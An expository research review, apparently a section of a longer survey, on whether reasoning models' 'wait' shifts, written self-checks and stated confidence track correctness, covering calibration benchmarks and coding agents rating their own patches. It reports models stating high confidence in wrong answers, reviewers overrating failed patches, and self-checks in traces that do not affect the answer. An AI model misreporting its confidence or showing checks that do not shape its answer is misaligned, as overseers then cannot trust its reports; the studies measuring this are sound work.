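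Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of many open models. In 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from models that rarely used the word, accuracy on MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. In 17 of those runs, "wait" continued to appear less than once per 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). One of these models improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. Its low starting score was partly due to a prompt that didn't suit the model before reinforcement learning.

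The word "wait" usually came from training data. Kou and colleagues looked at 14 models that developers had fine-tuned on reasoning traces. None of the starting models used the word, but 13 of the fine-tuned models did. If a model already used the word, reinforcement learning could make it more frequent. In one version of OLMo-3, it went from about 5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens to nearly 13. The same seems to have happened with R1-Zero. How often a model writes "wait" is a poor measure of how much it has learned about solving problems.

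### A million traces

A change of approach might still make an answer more likely to be right, wherever the words come from. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested this by training small open models with reinforcement learning and saving snapshots along the way. The main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It was tested on 130 cryptic crossword clues, 500 MATH problems and 500 Rush Hour puzzles, which involve sliding cars around a crowded grid to let one out. Each of 20 snapshots answered every item eight times at each of four temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses words, producing 723,200 traces in total. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, added 320,000 traces on only the maths problems.

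The researchers looked for reasoning shifts by searching each trace for phrases such as "wait", "hold on" and "I was wrong". Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each matching trace then changed course, for example by dropping a method or rejecting a candidate answer. Doubtful cases counted as no shift. People who read 100 traces without any of the phrases found no shifts. On a further 20 traces, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of the human annotators 18 times, although pairs of annotators agreed with each other only 70% of the time. This was a small test, and Kou and colleagues warn that automated judges can reverse trends that human labels show.

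d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro reserve the term "Aha!" moment for a rarer event. A problem $q$ at snapshot $k$ qualifies if it meets three conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}
&P_i(\text{correct} \mid q) < \delta_1 && \text{for every earlier snapshot } i < k \\
&P_i(\text{shift} \mid q) < \delta_2 && \text{for every earlier snapshot } i < k \\
&P_k(\text{correct} \mid q, \text{shift}) - P_k(\text{correct} \mid q) > \delta_3
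\end{aligned}$$

In words, the model had nearly always failed on the problem and had rarely changed course on it, but now its answers with such a shift are right more often than its answers overall. Each threshold $\delta$ defaults to 1/8. With the best-performing thresholds at each temperature, these events made up only 0.05% to 0.57% of the pairs of maths problem and snapshot.

Luck can easily satisfy the last condition. In one printed example, only one of eight answers contained a shift, and only that answer was scored as correct, so the formula gives a gain of 87.5 points. The answer shown is −1/27, but the question asks for a sum of absolute values, which can't be negative, so either the scoring or the printed example must be wrong.

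### Accuracy with and without a shift

Shifts of any kind appeared in 6.31% of all traces. In the main model's traces, accuracy was 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without. Most of that difference comes from combining three tasks. The model solved almost no Rush Hour puzzles, and its traces contained shifts far more often on those puzzles than on either of the other tasks. About 83% of its traces with a shift therefore came from Rush Hour. Even if shifts had made no difference to accuracy on any task, overall accuracy would have been about 5% with a shift and 16% without.

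The results for each task are more informative. The table includes DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero's successor, and GPT-4o, which the researchers tested without further training.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | about 0% | about 0% |
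| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 1.5% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, maths | 5.0% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o, maths | 2.5% | 33.8% | 65.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, maths | 5.0% | 20.4% | 54.3% |

Crosswords are the exception, but the evidence for this is weak. Only about 1,000 crossword traces contained a shift, and the prompt had told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed. In another of the paper's analyses, which covers the same number of traces, the crossword gap is 6.24 points in the opposite direction.

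One explanation for the maths results is that models change course more often on hard problems, which they would have got wrong anyway. To test this, the researchers compared answers to the same problem. The gap shrank from 18.4 points to 8.3 for the main model, from 37.9 to 8.3 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 17.6 to 5.3 for Llama, so differences in difficulty seem to account for more than half of the gap in all three. In crosswords, the advantage shrank from 10.5 points to 3.3, which could easily be chance.

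The remaining gap may arise because some attempts at a problem go wrong early and those are more likely to contain a "wait", so it does not show that changing course does harm. To measure harm, researchers would need to know how the same attempt would have ended without the shift. Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison with R1-Zero, a far larger model. They took questions on which it had reflected at least once, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers that contained reflection with those that did not. The reflective answers were more accurate on slightly more than half the questions.

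### A forced second look

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also forced the issue. After the model had answered, they asked it again with the same settings and added "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The main model's maths accuracy rose by 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second look turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. Crossword accuracy rose by only 0.45 points, and Rush Hour accuracy stayed near zero.

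These counts look different as shares of the answers that could have changed:

| Model, maths only | Accuracy before and after | Wrong answers put right | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% → 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% → 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2% → 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

When asked to reconsider, the main model changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rate as it corrected wrong ones. Its accuracy rose because two-thirds of its first answers were wrong, which left twice as many to correct as to spoil. Only Qwen2.5-7B corrected errors at a clearly higher rate than it introduced them, and Llama corrected them at a lower rate. A request to reconsider can evidently help a model that is usually wrong, but these results give little reason to think the models could tell which of their answers needed changing.

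The gain was largest where the main model had been most uncertain about its next words. In the most uncertain fifth of maths answers, accuracy rose by 15.4 points, compared with 5.8 in the rest. But those answers had also been much less accurate at first. Once the researchers controlled for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, uncertainty no longer reliably predicted a correct second answer in the full data, although it did in a smaller test on the final snapshot. Every reported version of the added sentence expressed doubt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of doubt from the effect of working through the problem again.

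### Small models and short answers

Training improved the main model only a little. Its accuracy rose from 31% to 35% on maths and from zero to 0.01% on Rush Hour. A model that improved so little may be a poor test for insight, but maths answers with a shift were also much less accurate in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

The R1 result is hard to interpret, though. R1 scored about 53% on MATH problems in this study, whereas DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero scored roughly 90% or better at every difficulty level by the end of training. The most likely cause of the lower score is the prompt, which set a hard limit of 750 tokens, or about 3,000 characters of English. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero's correct answers averaged almost 5,000 characters. A short limit penalises any attempt that starts again halfway through, and it applied to the small models too. The paper also gives inconsistent rates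 for how often R1 changed course, with at most 0.25% in the main text and about 5% in the tables.

### Doubt and announcements of success

People have an Aha experience when an answer comes to them, whereas a "wait" in a model's reasoning usually appears when the model re-examines an answer or drops it. If "wait" expresses doubt, lower accuracy after it is what a useful signal of doubt would produce. The finding is then little help in deciding how far to trust a model's statement that it has solved a problem.

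A shift is an informative but weak signal of doubt. If an overseer treated every trace with a shift as low confidence and every other trace as high confidence, the AUROC, calculated from the published rates, would be about 0.51 for the main model's maths answers and 0.53 for R1's, barely above chance. Shifts are too rare for this rating to work well. About 97% of the main model's wrong maths answers contained none, so the absence of a "wait" is no reason for confidence.

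Kou and colleagues tested more directly whether models use such words in response to mistakes. They gave models the opening steps of a correct solution, or the same steps with one arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait", "hmm" or a similar word appeared within two sentences. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 was better at distinguishing errors from correct steps in this way, but it also expressed doubt more readily in general. Kou and colleagues also cite Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that changes of direction in the written reasoning occur where probes detect a change in the model's internal state. Some of these passages therefore probably reflect a real change in the model's computation.

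An announcement such as "I've got it" would match the human Aha more closely. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-V3-Base stated the formula for $\sin 3a$, wrote "Aha! I can use this" and applied the formula to $\sin(a+2b)$, where it does not hold in general. This resembles a false insight, but one example can't show how often such announcements are wrong. To find out, researchers would have to mark announcements of success and count how many led to correct answers. The phrases that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro searched for are nearly all doubts and corrections.

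### Written checks that do not affect the answer

Traces also contain less dramatic signs of success, such as a check that ends in approval. A worked solution in the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 includes the remark "Wait, that seems too simplified", followed by a list of steps and "Yeah, that seems to check out". A model can learn such phrases from examples, so their presence doesn't guarantee that a check influenced the answer.

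Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured that influence. They slightly altered the numbers in one step of a trace, cut the trace off there, and prompted the model for its final result. They then compared the probability of the model's original final answer with and without the alteration. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the answer needed the step, and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered as well, to see whether the step could support the answer by itself. If $\Delta$ is the change in probability, the step's "true-thinking score" is

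$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lvert \Delta_{\text{earlier steps intact}} \rvert + \lvert \Delta_{\text{earlier steps altered}} \rvert\right)$$

They call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005, an average change of half a percentage point. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. All three are much larger than the models d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained. Removing the half of the steps with the lowest scores left Nemotron's accuracy largely unchanged, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it, so the score does reflect how much steps matter to accuracy.

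"Decorative" may be too harsh for some of these steps, because a check that finds no error should leave the answer unchanged, and a long solution often repeats information. Zhao and colleagues describe their method as approximate, and they tested it mainly on mathematics.

Their stronger evidence comes from cases in which a check should have changed the answer. They altered the numbers in the earlier steps but left a correct self-check in place. Sometimes the model used the check and recovered the right answer, and sometimes it did not use the check and gave a wrong one. A correct check can therefore appear in the trace without affecting the answer. When they adjusted the model's internal activity to make it use the checks it had not used, it recovered the right answer in at best about 51% of those cases.

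## Stated confidence on questions with known answers

Researchers can estimate how sure a model is indirectly, by counting doubtful phrases in its trace. They can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct, then check the answer against a key. They have mostly done this with exam questions, trivia and puzzles, because a program can easily mark thousands of such answers.

### How researchers obtain the number

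Most researchers ask for the number along with the answer. ConfidenceBench, a test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, follows each multiple-choice question with a request for a letter and then a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt defines 100 as complete certainty and 25 as a random guess among the four options. Michael and colleagues instead ask for a probability for every option. A number written after the answer can reflect the answer and any working, but a number written first can only be a forecast unless the model has already solved the problem in a hidden trace.

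Researchers can also ask the model the same question several times and treat the share of replies that agree as its confidence, instead of asking it for a number. This takes several times as much compute, and it assigns full confidence to a wrong answer if the model makes the same mistake every time.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large models could often estimate whether their own answers were true, and Lin and colleagues trained a model to express its uncertainty in words. Tian and colleagues (2023) showed that simply asking chat models for a probability gave useful numbers. Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared many ways of asking for confidence and found that the stated numbers were often too high, though more capable models tended to be better calibrated.

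A model's stated confidence is itself generated text, which shows in how often it is a round number. If a model used every whole percentage equally often, about 21% of its numbers would be multiples of five. In one of Michael and colleagues' tests, multiples of five made up 91% of the numbers from six chat models, four of which gave nothing else, and 61% of those from five reasoning models. A model may also pick up a number from the prompt. ConfidenceBench includes questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The prompt gave 25% as the figure for a random guess, and the stronger models usually stated that number on these questions, although they were right far more than a quarter of the time.

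Reading the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer letters doesn't solve this problem for models that reason in writing. Michael and colleagues point out that once a model has written that the answer should be C, it assigns a very high probability to the letter C, however weak its reasoning was.

### Fifteen models and one volunteer

ConfidenceBench has 200 private questions, fifty each on spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and unknowable facts. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on it three times each, along with one human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103, and the volunteer scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

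The two models' lead over the volunteer is tiny. Their own scores varied from run to run by several times as much, and a single person can't stand for people in general. The Brier score also rewards being right more often, so the last column gives the reference score for always stating one's own accuracy:

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
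| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The volunteer's confidence ratings cut the error in half, compared with 44% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So the two models matched the volunteer by knowing more answers, while the volunteer was better at telling which answers were right. Internet access probably helped the volunteer do this, since a person who looks up a word knows whether the search succeeded. The last two models would have done better by giving their own average every time.

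More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort, and the last two are too close to tell apart. Newer models weren't reliably better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst of the fifteen, was among Google's most recent.

### Confidence that moves too little with difficulty

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but the gap depended heavily on the questions. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law-school entrance exam, where they scored 58.6% on average. All but the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and school reading comprehension, where they did very well.

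Those sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built one, LifeEval, in which difficulty varies and the task stays the same. A model learns a person's sex and an age $a$ that the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death, $k$, and states the probability that the guess is within $r$ years of the truth, where $r$ is 1, 5, 10 or 20. American life tables give the true chance of success for any guess:

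$$q = P\big(\lvert Y - k\rvert \le r \;\big|\; Y \ge a,\ \text{sex}\big)$$

where $Y$ is the actual age at death. With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average and the true chance was 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years they stated 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Between the two, the chance of success changed by 82 points and confidence by only 46.

Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s as the hard-easy effect. It needs no vanity to explain it. Suppose that stated confidence moves by $\beta$ points for every point of change in the true chance $q$. Then

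$$\text{overconfidence at } q = (\bar p - \bar q) + (1-\beta)(\bar q - q)$$

where $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ are the averages over the whole test. If $\beta$ is below 1, overconfidence grows as questions get harder and turns into underconfidence when they get easy enough. The LifeEval averages imply a $\beta$ of about 0.56, and a straight line through them puts the crossing point at a success rate of about 66%.

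The averages combine chat models and reasoning models, which differed greatly. Michael and colleagues found that overconfidence rose with difficulty at a slope of 0.73 in the chat models and 0.17 in the reasoning models. A slope of 1 means that confidence does not respond to difficulty at all. Claude Haiku 3's slope was very close to 1, with an average confidence of about 80%, while DeepSeek-R1's was only 0.05. The average correlation between stated confidence and the true chance of success was 0.94 in the reasoning models and 0.48 in the others. Knowledge can't explain the difference, because both groups guessed about equally well. Their average chances of success were 54% and 53%, against a maximum of 57%.

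This is the best evidence that reasoning models give more informative numbers, but the task is unusual. LifeEval's questions are about the uncertainty of human lifespans, and a model can know a great deal about that and still be bad at noticing its own mistakes. The law-school puzzles are a more direct test of whether models notice their mistakes, but the analysis included only the 86 of 230 puzzles that every model gave a usable reply to. If the excluded puzzles were harder, the models were probably more overconfident on the full set. ffrench-Constant and colleagues avoided this bias by counting every refusal or unreadable reply as a random guess at 25%.

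### Wrong answers stated at 80% or more

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on work closer to an analyst's job. Six models from leading companies searched a folder of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions, each designed to need two to five linked look-ups. In one condition the folder held only the relevant documents, and in the other it also held many irrelevant ones. Each model attempted every question three times in each condition. With the irrelevant documents included, the models gave 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence. That confidence was 80 or above for 120 of them (72%) and below 50 for only 15.

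The 72% is the share of errors that came with high confidence, whereas calibration concerns the share of high-confidence answers that are errors. A perfectly calibrated model that states 90% on every question makes all its errors at 90%. The two measures can differ widely, as two of the six models show. With the full folder, 92% of the wrong answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and 78% of those from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came with a stated confidence of 80% or above. Both look bad on that measure, but when Fable 5 stated 90% or more, its stated confidence averaged 93.5% and it was right 89% of the time. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.6-sol were 98.4% and 81%.

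The 72% also depends on the marking. The marking program sometimes rejected a correct answer because of its form, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so a confident and correct answer could count as a confident error. When Sánchez rescored the answers after a partial human review, the share fell to about 50%. Even with short factual answers, a good part of a model's apparent overconfidence can come from marking errors.

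The same paper includes an easier quiz, in which models read values off a chart image and reached an answer in one or two steps. Comparing it with the document task is another way to see how confidence changes with difficulty. Each cell below gives the average stated confidence, followed by the share of answers marked right.

| | Chart quiz | Relevant documents only | Full folder |
|---|---|---|---|
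| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.9% / 97.1% | 98.5% / 82.9% | 97.7% / 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% / 97.1% | 91.8% / 89.4% | 88.2% / 80.5% |

GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence was about 98% on everything, so it looked almost perfectly calibrated on the charts, which were easy. Fable 5's confidence was lower and closer to its accuracy on the harder tasks, but its average also hardly changed between tasks. Better marking would raise the measured accuracy on the document task, so the real drop in accuracy is smaller than the table suggests. The tasks differ in kind as well as difficulty, and the comparison covers only two models.

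### A near-perfect average on portraits

GPT-5.6-sol also appears in a study where its calibration looks excellent. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, showed 198 portraits to 19 models that can read images. Each model judged whether a portrait was a photograph or AI-generated and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Of the 14 models tested in June 2026, most were overconfident, and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, by 29 points. Four weeks later the researchers tested five new releases. GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was 0.1 points above its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5's was 5.7 points below. (The paper's title goes on to say that models have not overtaken people's "calibration", but there the word means having no bias towards one answer. Fable 5 called nearly a quarter of the real photographs fake.)

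This kind of agreement between average confidence and accuracy is easily upset by changes in the scoring or the prompt. The researchers weighted accuracy so that real and generated faces counted equally, which gave GPT-5.6-sol 92.8%. Without the weighting, it was right on 180 of the 198 images, or 90.9%. When the researchers changed the four labelled examples shown before the test, its weighted accuracy fell as low as 84.5%. If its average confidence had stayed the same on that run, it would have been about eight points too high.

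Discrimination improved less. Kim and colleagues measured it by subtracting each model's average confidence on wrong answers from its average on right ones. The difference was within two points of zero for most of the June models. It was 8.5 points for GPT-5.6-sol, 9.3 for Fable 5 and 12.4 for GPT-5.6-luna, a cheaper model in the same family as sol. That is real progress in four weeks, but differences of this size are still only a modest help in deciding which portraits to check by hand.

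GPT-5.6-sol was therefore well calibrated on portraits and charts but badly overconfident on financial documents, all within the same few months. A model that is nearly calibrated on one kind of work may not be on another.

### Hesitant words and internal confidence

The models in the portrait study also explained each judgement in a sentence. The 3,738 explanations contained essentially no expressions of uncertainty, even though the models were wrong on many images and sometimes gave low confidence scores. By contrast, 49% of the people in an earlier study with the same images said they had relied partly on intuition. Readers who see only a model's explanation may miss uncertainty that its confidence score would show.

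Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared wording with internal confidence in seven open models. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how decisive each step of a reasoning trace sounded, from 0 to 1, and its ratings agreed well with those of human readers on short texts. The researchers estimated internal confidence in three ways: from the probabilities of the words, from the model's internal activity, and from how often ten fresh continuations from the same point agreed with the original step. If $D$ is the decisiveness of a step and $C$ its internal confidence, the step's faithfulness is

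$$F = 1 - \lvert D - C \rvert$$

Training on reasoning traces made models' answers sound less certain without much lowering the confidence measured from their word probabilities. On graduate-level science questions, the average decisiveness of Llama 3.1-8B's answers fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after such training, while its confidence by that measure rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79. The hesitant wording seems to be partly a style the model learned from the traces. Telling these models to express their uncertainty faithfully made almost no difference, although it had worked for models without reasoning training.

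The wording also responded only weakly to difficulty. DeepSeek-R1-8B answered 63% of olympiad-style maths problems correctly but only 6% of a set of very hard expert questions, while its decisiveness fell only from 0.83 to 0.68. Decisiveness is an average over all the steps of the trace, not a probability, so 0.68 doesn't mean the model expected to be right 68% of the time. But a reader judging by tone would be unlikely to guess that the model was right about ten times as often on the maths problems.

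The three internal measures also gave different results for the same traces. Across whole traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the measure based on word probabilities and 0.10 with the one based on fresh continuations. It is therefore unclear which internal measure the model's stated confidence should match.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

Outside research papers, the most visible figures on this subject come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests commercial models. Its AA-Omniscience test asks difficult factual questions and lets models say that they don't know. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is

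$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions the model did not answer correctly}}$$

In November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rates differ greatly between models of broadly similar ability. Figures from before October are not strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the question set that month, removing questions that had become too easy and correcting ambiguous ones.

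The guessing rate measures how readily a model abstains. It provides little information about calibration, because nobody asks the model for a probability. For example, suppose a hypothetical model is perfectly calibrated on 100 questions, with 90% confidence on 60 of them and 30% on the other 40. If it answers everything, it gets 66 right and 34 wrong, and its guessing rate is 100%. If it answers only the 60, it gets 54 right and 6 wrong and abstains on 40, so its guessing rate is 6 out of 46, or 13%. The model has the same knowledge and confidence in both cases. Only its threshold for answering has changed, which lowers the guessing rate but also means 12 fewer correct answers.

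A model can also easily get a very low rate by refusing to answer almost everything. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably knows few of the answers, once led Artificial Analysis' ranking of all the models it has tested, with a rate of 1%. The rate also differs from the share of a model's answers that are wrong. A model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed wrong on 59% of the rest would have a rate of 59%, but only about 28% of its answers would be wrong.

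The figures still matter to users, because when GPT-6.2 Astra can't answer a factual question correctly, it gives a wrong answer more often than it admits ignorance. Artificial Analysis (2025) blames tests that give credit for right answers and don't penalize wrong ones, so that a model scores best by always answering. But the firm also notes that an attempt that might fail can be useful in other work, such as writing new software. Such an attempt can also be useful on a hard mathematical problem, provided that the model makes clear that it might be wrong.

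### From quizzes to long and open problems

Nearly all the questions in these tests have known answers, and many of the tests offer four options. On those, blind guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. On open research problems, the success rate may be a few per cent or less, and confidence that responds too little to difficulty does the most harm there. Extending the straight line through the LifeEval averages to a 1% chance of success gives a stated confidence of about 29%. That extrapolation is unreliable, and overconfidence rose much less with difficulty in the best reasoning models. Even so, good calibration when models succeed 80% of the time doesn't show that they would be well calibrated when they succeed 1% of the time.

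Long solutions add another difficulty because small chances of error accumulate. If a proof has twenty steps and each has an independent 98% chance of being right, the whole proof has a 67% chance of being right. A model could judge every step accurately and still be far too sure of the result if it was as confident in the whole proof as in a typical step. In Sánchez's full folder, all six models correctly answered at least 92% of the questions with two look-ups, but between 38% and 71% of those with five. Agents that work for hours also get feedback along the way, such as failed tests, which a quiz question doesn't provide.

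Quizzes may also overstate how well a model can tell when it is right, because it may have seen some of the questions before. Michael and colleagues think it likely that the answers to some of their public question sets, such as the science trivia, were in the models' training data. Having seen a question before may make a model both correct and confident, and not recognizing another question would be a useful warning that its answer could be wrong. On a problem that nobody has solved, every correct solution is unfamiliar, so familiarity can't separate the right solutions from the wrong ones.

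## Coding and research agents judging their own finished work

An agent that repairs software can read the existing code and can usually run tests before it reports success. Kaddour and colleagues measured how well such agents estimate their chances of success on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software changes with tests that check whether a solution works. The changes averaged 107 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 22% and Claude Opus 4.5 27%.

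Fresh copies of the same model, not the agent that did the work, rated it. One copy read the task and the code before the attempt and gave a forecast. Others read a partial record after 25%, 50% and 75% of the agent's steps, and another reviewed the finished patch (the set of changes to the code). All had read-only access so that they couldn't see test results. The study therefore measures how well a model judges code by reading it, and a working agent that can run its own tests might do better.

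### Before and after the patch

| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast | Average estimate for finished patch | AUROC of forecasts | AUROC after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The reviewers of finished patches overestimated success by 34 to 55 percentage points. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.65, all worse than the 0.25 for a constant answer of 50%. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts put it below 30%.

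Reviewers had all the information forecasters had and more, yet their AUROC was lower for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch anchors the reviewer on how plausible it looks, whereas a forecaster has to think about what makes the task hard. In one example, the task was to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. The forecaster estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, which was that the solution needed the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software underneath, and the agent had no way to look it up. The reviewer saw tidy code that added the option for the right software version, wrote that the "logic seems sound", and gave an 82% chance of success to a patch that failed.

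The evidence that seeing a patch makes judgement worse is weak, because none of the three differences in AUROC was statistically significant. For Claude, the 95% interval ran from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. All three differences were in the same direction, but the models attempted the same 100 tasks, so the results aren't independent. Average confidence fell by 22 points for Gemini and 3 for Claude after the patches were shown, so the increase in the qutebrowser case wasn't typical. A safer reading is that seeing the patches didn't detectably improve the reviewers' ability to tell good ones from bad ones.

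A preference for their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence either. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. GPT had solved more tasks than Gemini in the main experiment.

### Doubt during the work

The agents' confidence fell as they worked. Between 25% and 75% of the way through, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success dropped from 58% to 17%, GPT's from 67% to 47%, and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. The agents seem to be recognizing that they are likely to fail, and an overseer might want to use the falling estimates to stop those attempts early.

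Claude's confidence during an attempt would have been a poor warning of failure, because it fell on successful and failed attempts alike. The averages for the two groups stayed within five points of each other. Claude's estimates fell in 97% of attempts, and they fell slightly more on the attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). By the 75% mark, Claude was underconfident by 10 points, and its AUROC was only 0.52, close to chance. One possible reason is that unfinished work resembles failing work, since both lack the repair. Claude's average estimate rose back to 61% for finished patches.

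Gemini was a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work, but that figure is very uncertain because there were only 22 successes.

### Lower confidence and better judgement

Kaddour and colleagues also told some reviewers to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before giving an estimate. This produced the best calibration of the three main methods. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

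A prompt can achieve this by lowering every estimate or by lowering mainly the estimates for patches that fail. To separate the two, the researchers measured how far the bug-hunting prompt lowered each estimate:

| Model | Drop on patches that worked | Drop on patches that failed | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-hunting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
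| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT, the prompt only lowered its stated confidence across all tasks. The researchers got a much better result by applying Platt scaling to the ordinary reviews. This method fits a curve that converts stated confidence into a success rate, and it cut GPT's calibration error to 0.01. An error that low is easy to reach if the curve is fitted to the same tasks it is scored on, and this kind of rescaling can't improve discrimination.

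Looking for bugs did seem to help the other two models. The ordinary reviewer gave 85% to a failed patch for the Open Library website that added a missing identifier to a list of fields. The bug-hunting reviewer read further, saw that another function would still leave the field out of the response, and gave the patch 25%. Both models' scores dropped more on failed patches than on successful ones, but the difference was not statistically significant for either model. Bug-hunting reviewers also took nearly twice as many steps and cost \$0.52 a patch, compared with \$0.23 for ordinary reviewers, so the gain may come from reading more code as well as from looking for bugs.

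Of two ways to combine GPT's forecast with its ordinary review, the better calibrated was, if anything, worse at distinguishing patches that worked from those that failed. Taking the lower of the two numbers gave a calibration error of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.57, while taking the higher gave a calibration error of 0.44 and an AUROC of 0.68.

### Training an agent to predict its own failure

Training might succeed where prompts don't. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. With every action, the agent stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed. Training rewarded it for probabilities close to the actual outcome, as measured by the Brier score.

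Across four versions of the training, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, though Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to attempts that succeeded, and the agents' average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always gave 5.7% as its confidence would have a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

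Training raised AUROC over the first three steps of an attempt from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, to remove the effect of some tasks being harder. There, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it, with no reliable improvement. The agents had become better at recognising which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts were going wrong. This helps in deciding which tasks to hand to a person, but does little to help someone choose between several attempts at the same task.

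In a second text game, TextWorld, the trained agent did get better at telling its attempts apart, by 0.07 over the first three steps, but this advantage disappeared over the full attempt. The agents were also weak by current standards, succeeding in about 20% of attempts in ALFWorld, and a stronger model may have more to learn from.

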